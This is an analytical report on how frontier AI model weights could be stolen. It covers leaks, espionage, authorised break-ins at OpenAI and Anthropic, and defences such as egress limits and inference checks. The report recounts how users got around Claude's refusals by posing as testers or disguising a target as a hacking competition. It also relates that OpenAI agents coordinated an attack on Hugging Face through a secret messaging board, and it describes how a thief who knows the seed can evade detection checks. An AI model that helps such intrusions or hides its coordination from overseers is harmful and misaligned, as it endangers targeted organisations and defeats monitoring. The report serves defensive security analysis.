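The security company CrowdStrike attributes more than 58% of state-sponsored intrusions at technology companies to China-linked hackers, and suggests that AI capabilities are among their likely targets (eWeek's *CrowdStrike Report Flags China-Linked Espionage Risk to AI IP*). This figure covers the whole technology industry, so it doesn't show how often hackers attack AI developers.

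The best-documented efforts by Chinese companies are aimed at distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy customer could match. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that by September Anthropic said it had disrupted such efforts by seven Chinese labs in eight months. Developers publicise distillation partly because they want governments to act against it, but they have much less reason to publicise a break-in. OpenAI calls itself one of the most targeted organisations in the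 world, but it hasn't published a count of the attempts.

### Are people with access the main danger?

In two of the three cases, LLaMA and miqu, the weights leaked through people to whom the developer had given them. Three cases are far too few to show that most leaks happen this way. If such people caused only a quarter of all leaks, they would still account for at least two leaks in a random sample of three about 16% of the time. If they caused half, this would happen half the time.

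It is also not certain that an approved researcher leaked LLaMA. Somebody could have stolen the file from the researcher's computer, which would make the leak a remote intrusion. The identifier in the file would point to the researcher in either case.

Among the breaches, by contrast, only the Mythos case had an apparent insider. No insider is known to have helped in the 2023 intrusion at OpenAI or in the TanStack and LiteLLM attacks. Ding, who was convicted, and Alfozan, who faces allegations, were insiders at frontier developers, but neither case involved weights. Taken together, these incidents don't point to either insiders or remote intrusion as the main route.

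The developers' loose control of the three models better explains the leaks. Meta sent its weights to researchers who filled in a form, and Mistral's chief executive said his company had distributed its model openly. The developers had already delivered the files, so neither leaker had to get them out of a guarded network. By contrast, Anthropic's security chief, Jason Clinton, told VentureBeat in 2023 that he spent almost half his time protecting the file that holds Claude's weights. OpenAI said that year that it shared the weights of its unreleased models only with Microsoft. No weights that either company chose to keep private have since appeared in public.

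The leaks are therefore weak evidence about the security of a frontier developer's own network, but good evidence about what happens when a developer hands out copies of its weights. If Anthropic had given the weights to its 40 Mythos partners, and each had an independent 1% chance of leaking them in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year would have been about 33%. David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access to the model, and that this made unauthorised use nearly inevitable. Anthropic let its partners use the model but kept the weights, which probably prevented a much worse outcome.

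### Would anyone hear about a state theft?

The three leaks are known because someone posted the files publicly. A state that stole a frontier model would have strong reason to keep the theft secret. It could run the model on its own isolated machines for hacking or research, where no outsider would see the copy. Markers like the watermark in miqu and the identifier in LLaMA would not help a developer that never saw the stolen file or the model's outputs.

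The developer might notice the theft, but many victims of state hackers took about a year to discover the intrusion, and by then some of the logs had expired. A suspiciously good foreign model would not prove theft either. If a Chinese model started to answer like Claude, most observers would attribute this to distillation, probably correctly.

The absence of a known theft is weak evidence that none has happened. Suppose someone thought there was a 10% chance that a state had already stolen a frontier model's weights, and a 30% chance that the public would have heard by now if one had. Hearing nothing should lower their estimate of theft only to about 7%. If the public would hear about 90% of such thefts, the estimate should fall to about 1%. These numbers are illustrative, and the true chance that the public would hear about a theft is unknown.

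Lindner goes much further, arguing that if "some random Discord online forum" could get access to Mythos, China must already have done so. He offers no direct evidence, and his argument is about access to the model, which is far easier to get than its weights. The Discord group also had a member who worked for a contractor. Chinese companies are still using thousands of fake accounts to distill Claude, which is some evidence against a theft, since they would have little need to if they had its weights. But an intelligence service that stole the weights might not share them with companies.

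A developer that discovered a theft might not announce it. OpenAI told its staff and board about the 2023 intrusion that April, but executives decided against telling the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They didn't think the hacker had ties to a foreign government, and the company did not alert the FBI, according to Fortune (2024). The public learned of the intrusion from the New York Times about fifteen months later. A theft of weights would be far more serious, and the developer would probably tell the government. But officials might want the theft kept secret so they could watch the thieves or protect the source that exposed them.

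Even members of Congress seem to lack a full account of past attempts. At the end of September 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with China, wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. Alper reported that he asked each company for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to access its weights. None of the companies immediately responded to Reuters' request for comment.

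## Authorised break-ins and tests of AI-driven hacking

AI developers say little about the attacks they suffer, but they do run bug bounty programmes, which invite outside researchers to test their systems and pay them for the flaws they report. In 2026 the security firm Hacktron broke into OpenAI, and another firm, Cathedral, broke into Anthropic. Both reported their findings through these programmes. Both firms used AI for much of the work, and neither needed an insider. Nobody has reported that either firm reached model weights.

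### From a help forum to OpenAI's code

Hacktron got into OpenAI's main internal code repository on July 25, 2026, less than 72 hours after it found the first flaw it used. Hacktron's *Hacking OpenAI* (2026) describes a two-stage break-in. Another company, Discourse, hosts OpenAI's public help forum and makes its software. The researchers took control of the forum's server by uploading a picture that a flawed component mishandled. From the server, they could get the login tokens of people who had signed in to the forum with their OpenAI accounts. A second flaw, in OpenAI's own login system, let those tokens also open the same people's accounts on ChatGPT and on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

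Bradbury (2026), in *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI*, notes that this potentially exposed many accounts, since OpenAI uses the forum for customer support. Some belonged to OpenAI employees, one of whom had connected Codex to the company's code on GitHub. This meant the researchers could reach the repository without breaking into it. They told the employee's Codex to propose a harmless change to a documentation file, then stopped. OpenAI fixed the login flaw about 14 hours after Hacktron's first report and paid a bounty of $6,500.

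Storm-0558 had exploited a similar mistake at Microsoft, where a credential for a less important service also worked on a more important one. Hacktron says the attack would have worked equally well through any other service that used OpenAI's login, so the employees' accounts were only as safe as the weakest of those services.

AI shortened the hardest technical step. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 found the flaw in the image component. The component's developers had corrected it the year before without labelling the change as a security fix, and Discourse's software still contained the older version. Opus 4.8 could exploit the flaw only with a standard protection switched off. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on the evening of July 24, and within three hours it had an attack working on one of the researchers' own machines. By the next morning it had broken into the researchers' practice Discourse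 site. The model refused to attack remote machines, so the researchers disguised the site as a hacking competition.

Human researchers still did the planning. They chose the target and suspected that a forum might lead to OpenAI's other services. They also carried out the later stages by hand, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools*. Hacktron itself writes that skilled human guidance remained important. The 72 hours don't include earlier work. The team had started studying AI developers a few months before and already understood a good deal about OpenAI's systems.

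The break-in took a few hours of human time. It was part of a two-month project in which three researchers used the same image flaw against several companies, including Slack and Meta, and spent less than $3,000 on AI in total. Adapting the attack to a new company usually took a day or two. The researchers sent thousands of images and repeatedly crashed the software that processed them, but they know of only one company, Shopify, that noticed.

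Accounts differ on how far OpenAI had authorised this. Tom's Hardware describes the researchers as working under the bug bounty programme, but OpenAI says the programme explicitly excluded the forum and that it paid only for the flaw in its own login system. The two companies also differ on what the researchers read. Hacktron says it accessed no internal code, while OpenAI's review found "limited reads" of metadata and code changes in private repositories, according to Mint. Both statements could be true, since an agent preparing a change to a file would normally look at something in the repository first.

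A hostile intruder could have taken much more. People familiar with OpenAI's systems told Mint that the repository holds the algorithmic secrets that make the company's models faster and more efficient, though it is not thought to contain the weights.

### Into Anthropic through its suppliers

Cathedral's agents took less than 12 hours to get into Anthropic's internal systems, through software that Anthropic and many other companies use for sales and administration. Former members of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, had founded the start-up only months earlier. It reported the break-in to Anthropic in early October. The public accounts come from a Washington Post article, and the newspaper had seen a draft of Cathedral's report. These accounts don't name the software suppliers or describe the flaws.

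TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* says that the 12 hours came after Cathedral's human researchers had tried for a few days to get in, failed, and handed the job to AI agents. Anthropic says the researchers spent those days attacking its own software and only then turned to its suppliers' products. If both accounts are right, Cathedral changed its method and its target at the same time, so its success could be due to the agents, the easier target or both. Playtech's *Agenții AI ai unui startup asociat lui Elon Musk ar fi spart* points out that the published details do not show how much the agents did without human help.

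Cathedral and Anthropic also disagree about what the agents reached. Cathedral lists meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages, some of them about advanced models. Anthropic acknowledges that the agents reached a "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems, which held business contacts and basic account records for some customers and partners. It says they did not reach source code, weights or customers' conversations with Claude. According to Big Bang News' *Hackeo a Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic has not confirmed the kinds of data on Cathedral's list.

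Anthropic says its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. That is far quicker than in typical break-ins by state hackers, which have gone unnoticed for about a year. However, the monitoring may have missed other activity, and a team that expects to report its own break-in has less reason to hide than a spy does. Anthropic disconnected the affected services until the suppliers confirmed that they had fixed the flaws, and it found no sign that anyone else had exploited them.

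Inc. Russia reports that Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it did inside the systems. Cathedral replies that it kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with industry practice. Each company has a commercial interest in its account. Cathedral sells cybersecurity to the American government, and three federal agencies recently hired it. Anthropic is preparing to go public. Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI start-up Cognition, studied the findings and called them serious. He thought Anthropic could have managed its outside software better.

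| | Hacktron and OpenAI | Cathedral and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Way in | Another company's forum software, then a flaw in OpenAI's login system | Suppliers' software for sales and administration |
| Time quoted | Under 72 hours | Under 12 hours |
| Work before that | A few months of research on AI developers | Several days of failed attempts |
| What came within reach | Employees' ChatGPT and Codex accounts and the main code repository | Some sales, HR and IT systems; by Cathedral's account, Slack messages and meeting transcripts too |
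| Detection | No sign that OpenAI noticed before the report | Monitoring flagged some of the activity |

Both firms got in through software that the developer had not written, and flaws in that software could have exposed the suppliers' other customers. An unnamed official in the Trump administration told the Post that if such a young company could do this, China would probably not find it difficult. That inference is reasonable for the systems Cathedral reached, given that state hackers have got into Microsoft's corporate network at least twice, but it is much weaker for systems Cathedral did not reach.

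### State hackers who let AI do most of the work

Hackers working for states have used AI in a similar way, without the target's permission. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that a group it calls GTG-1002 was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to attack about 30 organisations around the world. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, Anthropic said with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The attackers got into some but not all of their targets, which included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

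The operators told Claude that they worked for a legitimate security firm and were testing defences. They split the attack into small tasks that each looked innocent. Fortune (2025) reports that Claude inspected the targets' systems, wrote code to exploit flaws, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Claude also identified the most valuable databases, much as Su Bin had chosen files for the hackers who broke into Boeing.

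According to Anthropic's report, quoted in Blaze Media's *'Unprecedented': AI company documents startling discovery after thwarting 'sophisticated' cyberattack*, Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work in the campaign. The figure doesn't measure the quality of that work. Claude sometimes presented publicly available information as a discovery, so the attackers had to check its results. Such errors would waste the time of a thief after one particular file, but they would matter less than in a broad search for intelligence, because the thief could test whether a stolen copy of the weights runs.

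Thoughtworks' *Anthropic's AI espionage disclosure* summarises why some security researchers doubted Anthropic's account. Anthropic published none of the technical traces that other companies could use to look for the same attackers, and AI developers stand to gain when businesses spend money on security. The critics also found it odd that state spies, who usually try to avoid attention, would send requests faster than any human could.

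The missing traces are a weakness, because outsiders can't check the attribution to China without them. The objection about noise is less convincing after Hacktron's project. Hacktron was noisy too, and as far as it knows only one company noticed. State hackers who attack 30 organisations may also accept that some will notice, as long as others don't.

Anthropic could see this campaign because the attackers ran it through Claude. If they had run an open-weight model on their own machines, no developer would have been able to see it that way. Thomas Ptacek, a security researcher quoted by Willison (2026), believes that a 2025 open-weight model with suitable software around it could already hack into most networks. This is one expert's opinion, not a test result, but if he is right, a state has little need to risk using an American company's service.

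A later attack may have gone further. Tom's Hardware mentions that in August 2026 hackers linked to China used AI to attack Taiwan's government, and calls it the first end-to-end autonomous cyberattack. The claim is hard to assess because only the attackers would know for certain how often a person stepped in. It is also weak evidence because it appears only in passing, in an article about a different break-in.

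### What government tests can measure

Real break-ins are a poor guide to how often AI-run attacks fail, because the public mostly learns of firms' and spies' successes. A testing laboratory can run the same attack many times and count the failures. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, does this with simulated company networks and also tests how well models find flaws in software.

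AISI's tests of models' ability to find security flaws suggest that keeping a capable model private delays attackers only briefly. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview when it announced the model. By April 30, 2026, about three weeks later, AISI had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos Preview at finding flaws (Willison, 2026), and GPT-5.5 was already generally available.

Success on a simulated network is harder to interpret because nobody is defending the network, so an agent can fail repeatedly and try again. If an agent succeeds in one attempt out of five, it has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. If each failed attempt also carries a 50% chance that defenders notice and shut the agent out for good, its chance of ever succeeding falls to about 33%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why an agent with a high success rate in a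 laboratory could have a much lower one at a company that monitors its systems. The lower rate depends on defenders noticing failed attempts, which most of the companies Hacktron tested apparently did not do.

The designers of a simulation also know that an attacker can reach the goal. A real network may have no route to the weights, or it may have one that nobody at the company knows about.

### Does AI help hackers more than insiders?

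AI has probably reduced the difficulty of remote intrusion faster than that of insider theft, because it supplies hacking skill that used to be scarce. Joshua Saxe, the technology chief of the AI security company Abundant Security, told Mint that until last year only a few thousand people were expert at finding software bugs. AI agents now offer some of that skill to people who lack it. According to the security company ThreatDown, criminals can pay as little as $800 for illicit access to the kind of AI account that Hacktron used, which has looser limits on hacking.

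The $3,000 that Hacktron spent does not include the researchers' pay. Three people working for two months at $200,000 a year each would add about $100,000. The total would still be well below the roughly $242,000 that Saudi officials gave Ahmad Abouammo, and it would cover attacks on several companies. AI's main effect was to let a small team attack many targets in a short time.

The saving matters less to the most capable states. A government that can assign 1,000 people to an operation for years already has enough hackers, so cheap AI labour gives it no new ability, though it can run more operations at once. Smaller states and criminal groups can attempt intrusions that used to be beyond them. AI is therefore likely to increase the number of outside attempts to break into AI developers, even if it does little for the strongest attacker.

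AI does not make insider theft much easier to arrange or much less risky. A recruiter still has to find a person with access and win their trust, and the employee still risks prison. AI mainly increases what one employee can find, as Alfozan's alleged use of OpenAI's internal tool suggests. The Hacktron researchers could read files in OpenAI's vast repository by asking ChatGPT, and an employee with the same permissions could do so during ordinary work.

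That helps a thief who wants scattered algorithmic insights much more than one who wants weights, because the main obstacle to stealing weights is gaining permission to copy the file.

AI could also make minor insiders more useful to attackers. A salesperson's login used to be little help to someone who wanted research secrets. If agents can get from sales software to messages about unreleased models, as Cathedral says its agents did, a state might no longer need to recruit an engineer. It could instead run a mixed operation, paying a junior employee for a login and leaving the rest to the agents.

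Defenders have the same tools and can also read all of their own code. OpenAI set up a large security drive after the summer's incidents. Its paper *The defender’s window is closing* describes an automated system that investigates reports of flaws, merges duplicates and tests whether an attacker could exploit each one. The system then finds an owner for the problem, sends engineers a tested repair and checks again after they have installed it.

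Most of those steps come after somebody has found the flaw, and the Hacktron case supports that emphasis. The break-in succeeded because a fix for the image component, which had existed for about a year, had not reached Discourse's software. Discourse had a fix ready within days of Hacktron's report. A developer can repair its own code that quickly, but it has to wait for suppliers to repair theirs, and both break-ins started with a supplier's software.

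Automated repair also does little against an employee who misuses access they were legitimately given, because there is no flaw to repair. If defenders fix flaws faster than attackers find them, AI could reduce intrusion and leave insiders as a larger share of the remaining risk. If attackers stay ahead, insiders' share will shrink. The public evidence from 2026 covers too few companies to show which is happening.

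### AI agents with an employee's access

Companies now give AI agents much of the access they give to staff. An agent that writes code needs to read the repository, and one that arranges meetings needs calendars and email. Hacktron used the employee's Codex, which already had permission to work in the repository, so a stolen ChatGPT login gave it nearly the same access to the code as the employee's own computer would have. Hacktron says it could also have reached Slack and email if employees had connected them.

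An agent may also misuse its access without a human thief. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 coordinated the attack on a secret messaging board, according to an analysis by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI took a week to find out that its own agents were responsible. Nobody has reported that the agents were after a developer's weights. But a week is long enough to do harm, and Hacktron got from its first flaw to OpenAI's repository in less than half that time.

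If developers use agents to run training or study models, some of those agents will need to work close to the weights, as the engineers who do this work now must. A company can limit an agent more strictly than a person in some ways. It can record everything the agent does and withdraw its permissions immediately, without a dismissal or a lawsuit. But the company may run many copies of the same agent, and an outsider who finds a way to mislead one copy can probably mislead the others the same way. This is less of a problem with employees, since two engineers with the same job rarely share the same weakness.

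### From business systems to the weights

The break-ins are good evidence that a small, skilled team with current AI can reach the ordinary business systems of a leading AI developer. They show little about the security of the systems that hold weights, because neither firm is known to have tried to reach those systems. Hacktron stopped as soon as it had proved its access to the repository. Anthropic stated that Cathedral did not access weights, but that could equally be because the weights were strongly protected or because the agents never looked for them.

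Access to business systems can still help a thief reach the weights. Slack messages and meeting transcripts could help the thief identify people worth targeting, as stolen email could in the BRICKSTORM campaign. The thief would also learn which suppliers the developer uses, and so where else to look for a way in.

Access to the code repository could be more dangerous than that, depending on what an intruder can change. Repositories hold the code for much of the software that trains and runs models, so a malicious change might eventually run on machines that can read the weights. Hacktron's change was harmless, and OpenAI did not accept it. The break-in did not test whether a careful reviewer would have stopped a well-disguised malicious change.

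Outsiders also can't tell from what Hacktron and OpenAI have said whether the access controls on OpenAI's more sensitive repositories rely on the same login system that accepted the forum's tokens. If they do, keeping those repositories separate offers less protection than it seems to. If the controls instead need a separate credential that exists only on a particular device, an intruder with an employee's ChatGPT account couldn't get into the repositories.

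A more informative test would start where these two stopped. A developer could give a team an ordinary engineer's account, put a dummy file the size of a real model behind the same protections as the weights, and see whether the team could find it, open it and get a complete copy out. It could then repeat the test with an employee who had agreed to help, to compare the two routes directly. No developer appears to have published the result of such a test.

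## How file size and network limits shape a theft

A thief who reaches a model's weights still has to get the whole file out. Over a network, the time this takes follows from a simple formula:

transfer time = (number of parameters × bits per parameter) ÷ bandwidth

The leading closed developers don't publish the sizes of their models, so this example uses an open-weight model. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) gives the model's size as 1.05 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. At 8 bits (one byte) each, they make a file of about 1.05 terabytes. The time needed to copy that file over a network depends partly on bandwidth, the number of bits the connection carries each second.

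| Bits per parameter | File size | 1 gigabit per second | 10 megabits | 2 megabits | 1 megabit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.1 terabytes | 4.7 hours | 19 days | 97 days | 194 days |
| 8 | 1.05 terabytes | 2.3 hours | 9.7 days | 49 days | 97 days |
| 4 | 525 gigabytes | 1.2 hours | 4.9 days | 24 days | 49 days |
| 1.15 | 151 gigabytes | 20 minutes | 1.4 days | 7 days | 14 days |

APT1's largest recorded theft averaged roughly two megabits per second, if Mandiant's figures are right. Transferring the 8-bit file at that speed would take about seven weeks. The hackers worked only intermittently, so their connection must have been faster than that average when they were active.

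State hackers can stay in a network for much longer than seven weeks. The BRICKSTORM intruders went undetected for 393 days on average, about four times as long as even the 97-day transfer would take. To make the transfer take the full 393 days, a developer would have to limit the thief to about 2.7 gigabytes a day, or a quarter of a megabit per second.

Size also helps the defender because part of a model is probably worth much less than the whole. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) makes this assumption in its model of such attacks. The hackers who took some of F5's source code could use what they had, but if a developer cuts off a thief halfway through copying the weights, the thief may be left without a working model.

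### Capping what leaves the network

An egress limit is a cap on how much data can leave a protected network in a given time. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes through its connection, however they got in. The cap works even if nobody recognises the thief, because a hacker with a forged token and an engineer with genuine permission send the file over the same connection, which takes both equally long.

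The cap does not stop a person from carrying the file out. *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* notes that weights can leave a data centre only through its internet connection or physically, for example on a hard drive. A pocket-sized drive can hold 1.05 terabytes. Someone who copies the file and walks out within two hours gets it out faster than the fastest connection in the table would.

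With a strict egress limit, insiders account for a larger share of the remaining risk, but only those who can physically reach the machines and carry the weights out of the building. An insider who administers the limit is a separate problem, because they might raise it.

An upload limit also can't stop hackers from running the model inside the developer's data centre. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, by Ryan Greenblatt, describes this as less bad than losing the weights, though it could still cause huge problems.

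### Why a public service can't close the connection

A developer could cut outgoing traffic almost to zero on an isolated research cluster, but not on the machines that run a model for millions of users, because those machines have to send out answers. In early 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company generated about 100 billion words a day. At six characters per word, including the space, that is 600 gigabytes a day. A thief who controlled all of that traffic could send the 1.05-terabyte file in under two days.

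The volume today is probably higher, and images add far more than text. Brown and colleagues assume that a typical user receives ten pages of text a day and that a single image would multiply that user's traffic by about fifty.

Greenblatt proposed keeping a model's total uploads below the size of its weights, or at least not far above it. He argued that if customers wanted vastly more text from a model than it was trained on, the company would do better to spend its money training a stronger one. Under a common rule for efficient training, a model is trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the number of tokens it later generates should be within a few orders of magnitude of its number of parameters. Much of what a model processes also doesn't have to leave the company's network, including customers' prompts, rejected drafts and intermediate reasoning.

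The company can compress the remaining output with the help of a weaker model whose theft it could tolerate. One copy of the weak model runs next to the strong model, and another runs outside the protected network. Both copies make the same predictions about the next word, so the machines inside the network send only the information needed to correct those predictions. The machines outside then rebuild the full answer for the customer.

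Greenblatt considered a hypothetical GPT-6 with 100 terabytes of weights that writes a short book for every person on Earth. Compressed to a tenth of a bit per token, the books would total 10 terabytes, a tenth of the model's size. But an experiment in the same proposal got only somewhat below one bit per token, and he thought a tenth of a bit unlikely without further measures. At one bit per token, the books would take up as much space as the model, and about 95 times as much as a model the size of Mistral Large 4.

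The proposal therefore looks better for a huge model with few customers than for a smaller, widely used one. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024) added in its favour that newer reasoning models probably do more computing per token that the customer sees. Greenblatt, who says he is not a security expert, gave the proposal about a 25% chance of cheaply forcing attackers to use physical theft. He gave about 60% to the weaker claim that compressing and restricting uploads would be a useful line of defence.

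Rinberg and colleagues have since measured how much chatbot answers can be compressed. A general-purpose model shrank them to 18% of their original size without losing a word. Versions of it trained for particular topics reached 9%, or 10% when software inferred the topic from the prompt. At 10%, OpenAI's 100 billion words a day would compress to roughly 25 gigabytes. A thief who controlled all of that output would need about six weeks to send the 1.05-terabyte file, compared with less than two days without compression.

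A more extreme design lets the strong model only answer ten yes-or-no questions from a weaker one. In tests, the weaker model then solved 23% to 72% of the problems that it had failed and the strong model could solve on easier benchmarks, and 7% to 38% on harder ones. At ten bits per customer request, a thief would need 840 billion requests to get the whole file out.

These results probably overstate how well the design works, because the strong model had the correct answers. Much of the improvement also came from the weaker model working through the problems again. On school mathematics problems, it recovered 19% when it answered its own questions, compared with 23% when the strong model answered them. On a harder mathematics competition, it did better without the strong model. The method is untested on open-ended requests such as advice or creative writing, which make up a good part of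 what customers want.

### How far a thief can shrink the weights

Compression also helps thieves by shrinking the file they have to move. Developers often run models at 8 or 4 bits per parameter instead of 16, with little loss of accuracy. A thief can compress the weights further, because the stolen copy doesn't have to run well immediately and extra training can later recover some of the lost accuracy.

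Brown and colleagues stored the weights of two small open-weight models at very low precision, trained the damaged models further, and measured their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test where guessing gets about 25%.

| Model | Bits per parameter | Score before | Score after compression and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 56.5 | 55.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 56.5 | 54.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 56.5 | 48.4 |
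| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 70.5 | 65.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 70.5 | 61.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.5 | 70.5 | 48.5 |

The smaller model lost very little when compressed to 1.15 bits per weight, which is about 14 times smaller than the 16-bit original, although the paper reports 16 times. The repair training used a billion tokens, about 0.01% of the model's original training text. The larger model lost much more, but it received only a twentieth as much repair training, so the experiment doesn't show whether larger models are harder to compress.

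The paper also suggests that a 70-billion-parameter model might shrink 160-fold. That estimate is based only on how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals. Nobody in the study ran the compressed model to see whether it still worked, so the evidence is much weaker than for the small models.

If a frontier model compressed as well as Qwen2-1.5B did, the 97-day transfer would take 14 days. It is far from certain that one would, because nobody has published such a test on a frontier model, and a score on one multiple-choice test is weak evidence of how well a compressed model would do harder work such as writing software. Developers can't do much to prevent compression. Brown and colleagues trained a model to resist it, but this made the model only 3% to 10% harder to compress.

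One estimate covers a thief who has to hide the data in a model's ordinary answers. It assumes a 1.8-trillion-parameter model at 16 bits, with 100 million daily users. The thief controls 200,000 of those users and can use a tenth of the data each one receives. With text alone, the whole file would take about 6,000 days, or more than 16 years. Shrinking the file 32-fold cuts this to about 190 days. If each user also receives an image a day, the smaller file takes under four days.

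The 32-fold compression figure favors the thief, since it means half a bit per parameter, and Qwen2-1.5B had already lost 8 points at slightly more than that. The chance of success is even less certain because it depends on how likely the developer is to catch the thief each day. The paper assumes 0.1%, which gives the 190-day theft about an 83% chance of success. With a 1% daily chance of detection, that falls to about 15%.

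### Checking answers for hidden data

A developer can also try to detect hidden data in its model's answers. A server picks each token using the model's probabilities and random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. If the developer records the seed, a second, trusted server can rerun the prompt and work out which tokens the first should have produced. A hacked server that hides data in its answers has to change some of those tokens.

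Uncompromised servers also produce some mismatches, because chips can round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next. A thief can try to pass off the mismatches caused by the theft as these harmless ones.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* calculated how much data hidden in a model's answers could pass such a check undetected. For a model with 30 billion parameters, it was less than 0.5% of what the answers could carry without the check, which slows a thief at least 200-fold. In the paper's example, leaking a terabyte-sized model would take more than 200 days instead of about a day. The calculation counts every bit the check would let through, so a real thief would probably be slower.

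The check works only if the thief has not compromised the second server or the logs, does not control the seed, and has no other way to send data out, such as the timing of messages. The thief also must not know which answers the developer will recheck. The developer can then check a small sample. If 1% of answers contain hidden data, rechecking 460 random answers gives a 99% chance of including at least one that does.

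False alarms are a bigger practical problem. The paper's abstract gives a false-positive rate of 1%, while its main text gives 0.01%. If the rate applies to each token independently, about 5% of honest 500-token answers would trigger a false alarm at 0.01%, and nearly all would at 1%.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, found that false alarms could make the earlier method unusable. They set it to raise an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous, then tested it on sequences of 250 answers. It raised alarms on at least 98% of the honest sequences and missed one kind of attack completely. The test is a little harsh, because the earlier paper let each developer decide when to raise an alarm.

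Their own test adds up weak evidence over many answers. It keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1%, as long as the model, its software and the mix of prompts stay the same as during calibration. It raised no false alarms on honest traffic, and it caught every attack by a thief who didn't know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers.

A thief who did know the seed could leak more slowly and sometimes avoid detection. The test always caught leaks of 0.026 bits per token from one model but never caught leaks of 0.030 from another, because the second model's honest answers contained more mismatches. At 0.030 bits per token and 100 billion words a day, the 1.05-terabyte file would take more than six years to leak. Compressing the file to 1.15 bits per parameter first would reduce that to about a year. Both figures assume that the thief controls every answer the company sends,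 and that checking more than 250 answers would still not reveal the leak.

That rate is very slow for weights but quick for a password or encryption key. A 256-bit key would fit into about 17 answers of 500 tokens each. A thief who already had an encrypted backup of the weights would only need to get the key out of the network.

### What a thief needs to run a stolen copy

To run a stolen model, a thief needs accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, but far fewer than the developer used for training. NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512* states that Mistral trained Mistral Large 3, a 675-billion-parameter model, on 3,000 of NVIDIA's H200 chips. According to LLM Stats, the trained model can run on a single node of H200s, which normally means one server with eight chips.

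The larger Mistral Large 4 would barely fit on a server with eight H200s. They have about 1.1 terabytes of memory, and the 8-bit weights alone would fill nearly all of it, leaving little room for the data the model handles as it runs. The model uses only 52 billion parameters for each token, which saves computation, but the server still has to hold all 1.05 trillion in memory. A thief who wanted to serve thousands of people or run thousands of agents would need many such servers.

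Free software such as vLLM can run many published models, but it may not work with a private model whose design differs from theirs. In that case, the thief would have to steal the developer's own serving code or write a replacement. The code and settings are tiny compared with the weights, so an egress limit would hardly slow their theft, but the thief would need to know which files to take. Engineers who have worked on large models could probably fill in gaps, and a state or a rival AI company is likely to have such engineers already. An insider from the team that runs the model could spare them much trial and error.

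A thief who steals a heavily compressed copy has to train it before it works properly. Even a short training run to repair a trillion-parameter model takes more machines and expertise than using the model.

### Secrets too small for an egress limit

Limits on data transfer hardly affect the theft of algorithmic insights, the methods behind a model, because they take up so little space. At 1 megabit per second, the 5 gigabytes of files that TeamPCP offered for sale as Mistral's would take about 11 hours to transfer. An engineer can also describe a training method in conversation, without sending any data.

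Insights are harder to use than weights because the thief still needs the data, chips and money to train a model.

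## Expert assessments, developers' own threat models and forecasts

No formula gives the chance that a thief will reach a model's weights, so researchers who want to estimate it have had to ask experts. For RAND's 2024 study *Securing AI Model Weights*, experts helped rate 38 attack methods by how likely each class of attacker is to succeed with them. The attacker classes and security levels in this report come from that study. Developers have also said which attackers they aim to stop, and a few writers have predicted when and how a theft will happen.

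### How RAND made its ratings

RAND interviewed 32 experts, although its report's conclusion gives the number as 31. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. Six worked on information security for governments, six were prominent in the security industry, four were independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers, and only two specialised in insider threats.

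The list of attacks came mainly from published work and the experts' suggestions. RAND included an attack if it found evidence that somebody had carried it out successfully. It also included attacks that most of the experts who commented thought new but likely, and a few that several experts said had happened in secret. It grouped the 38 attacks into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- compromising credentials
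- undermining the access control system
- bypassing the main security system
- attacks specific to AI
- unusual access to data or networks, such as wiretaps
- physical access
- supply-chain attacks
- human intelligence

The experts first gave their own estimates, then commented on draft scores and debated them at workshops. Most commented on fewer than half of the attacks, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong. The published scores are therefore RAND's judgment of the experts' central view rather than an average of 32 complete sets of answers.

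RAND disregarded any opinion that existing evidence contradicted, such as a claim that a class of attacker could not do something it had already done several times. This is sensible, but it may push the scores up a little, because known cases can refute a claim that an attack is infeasible, but a lack of them can't refute a claim that it is feasible.

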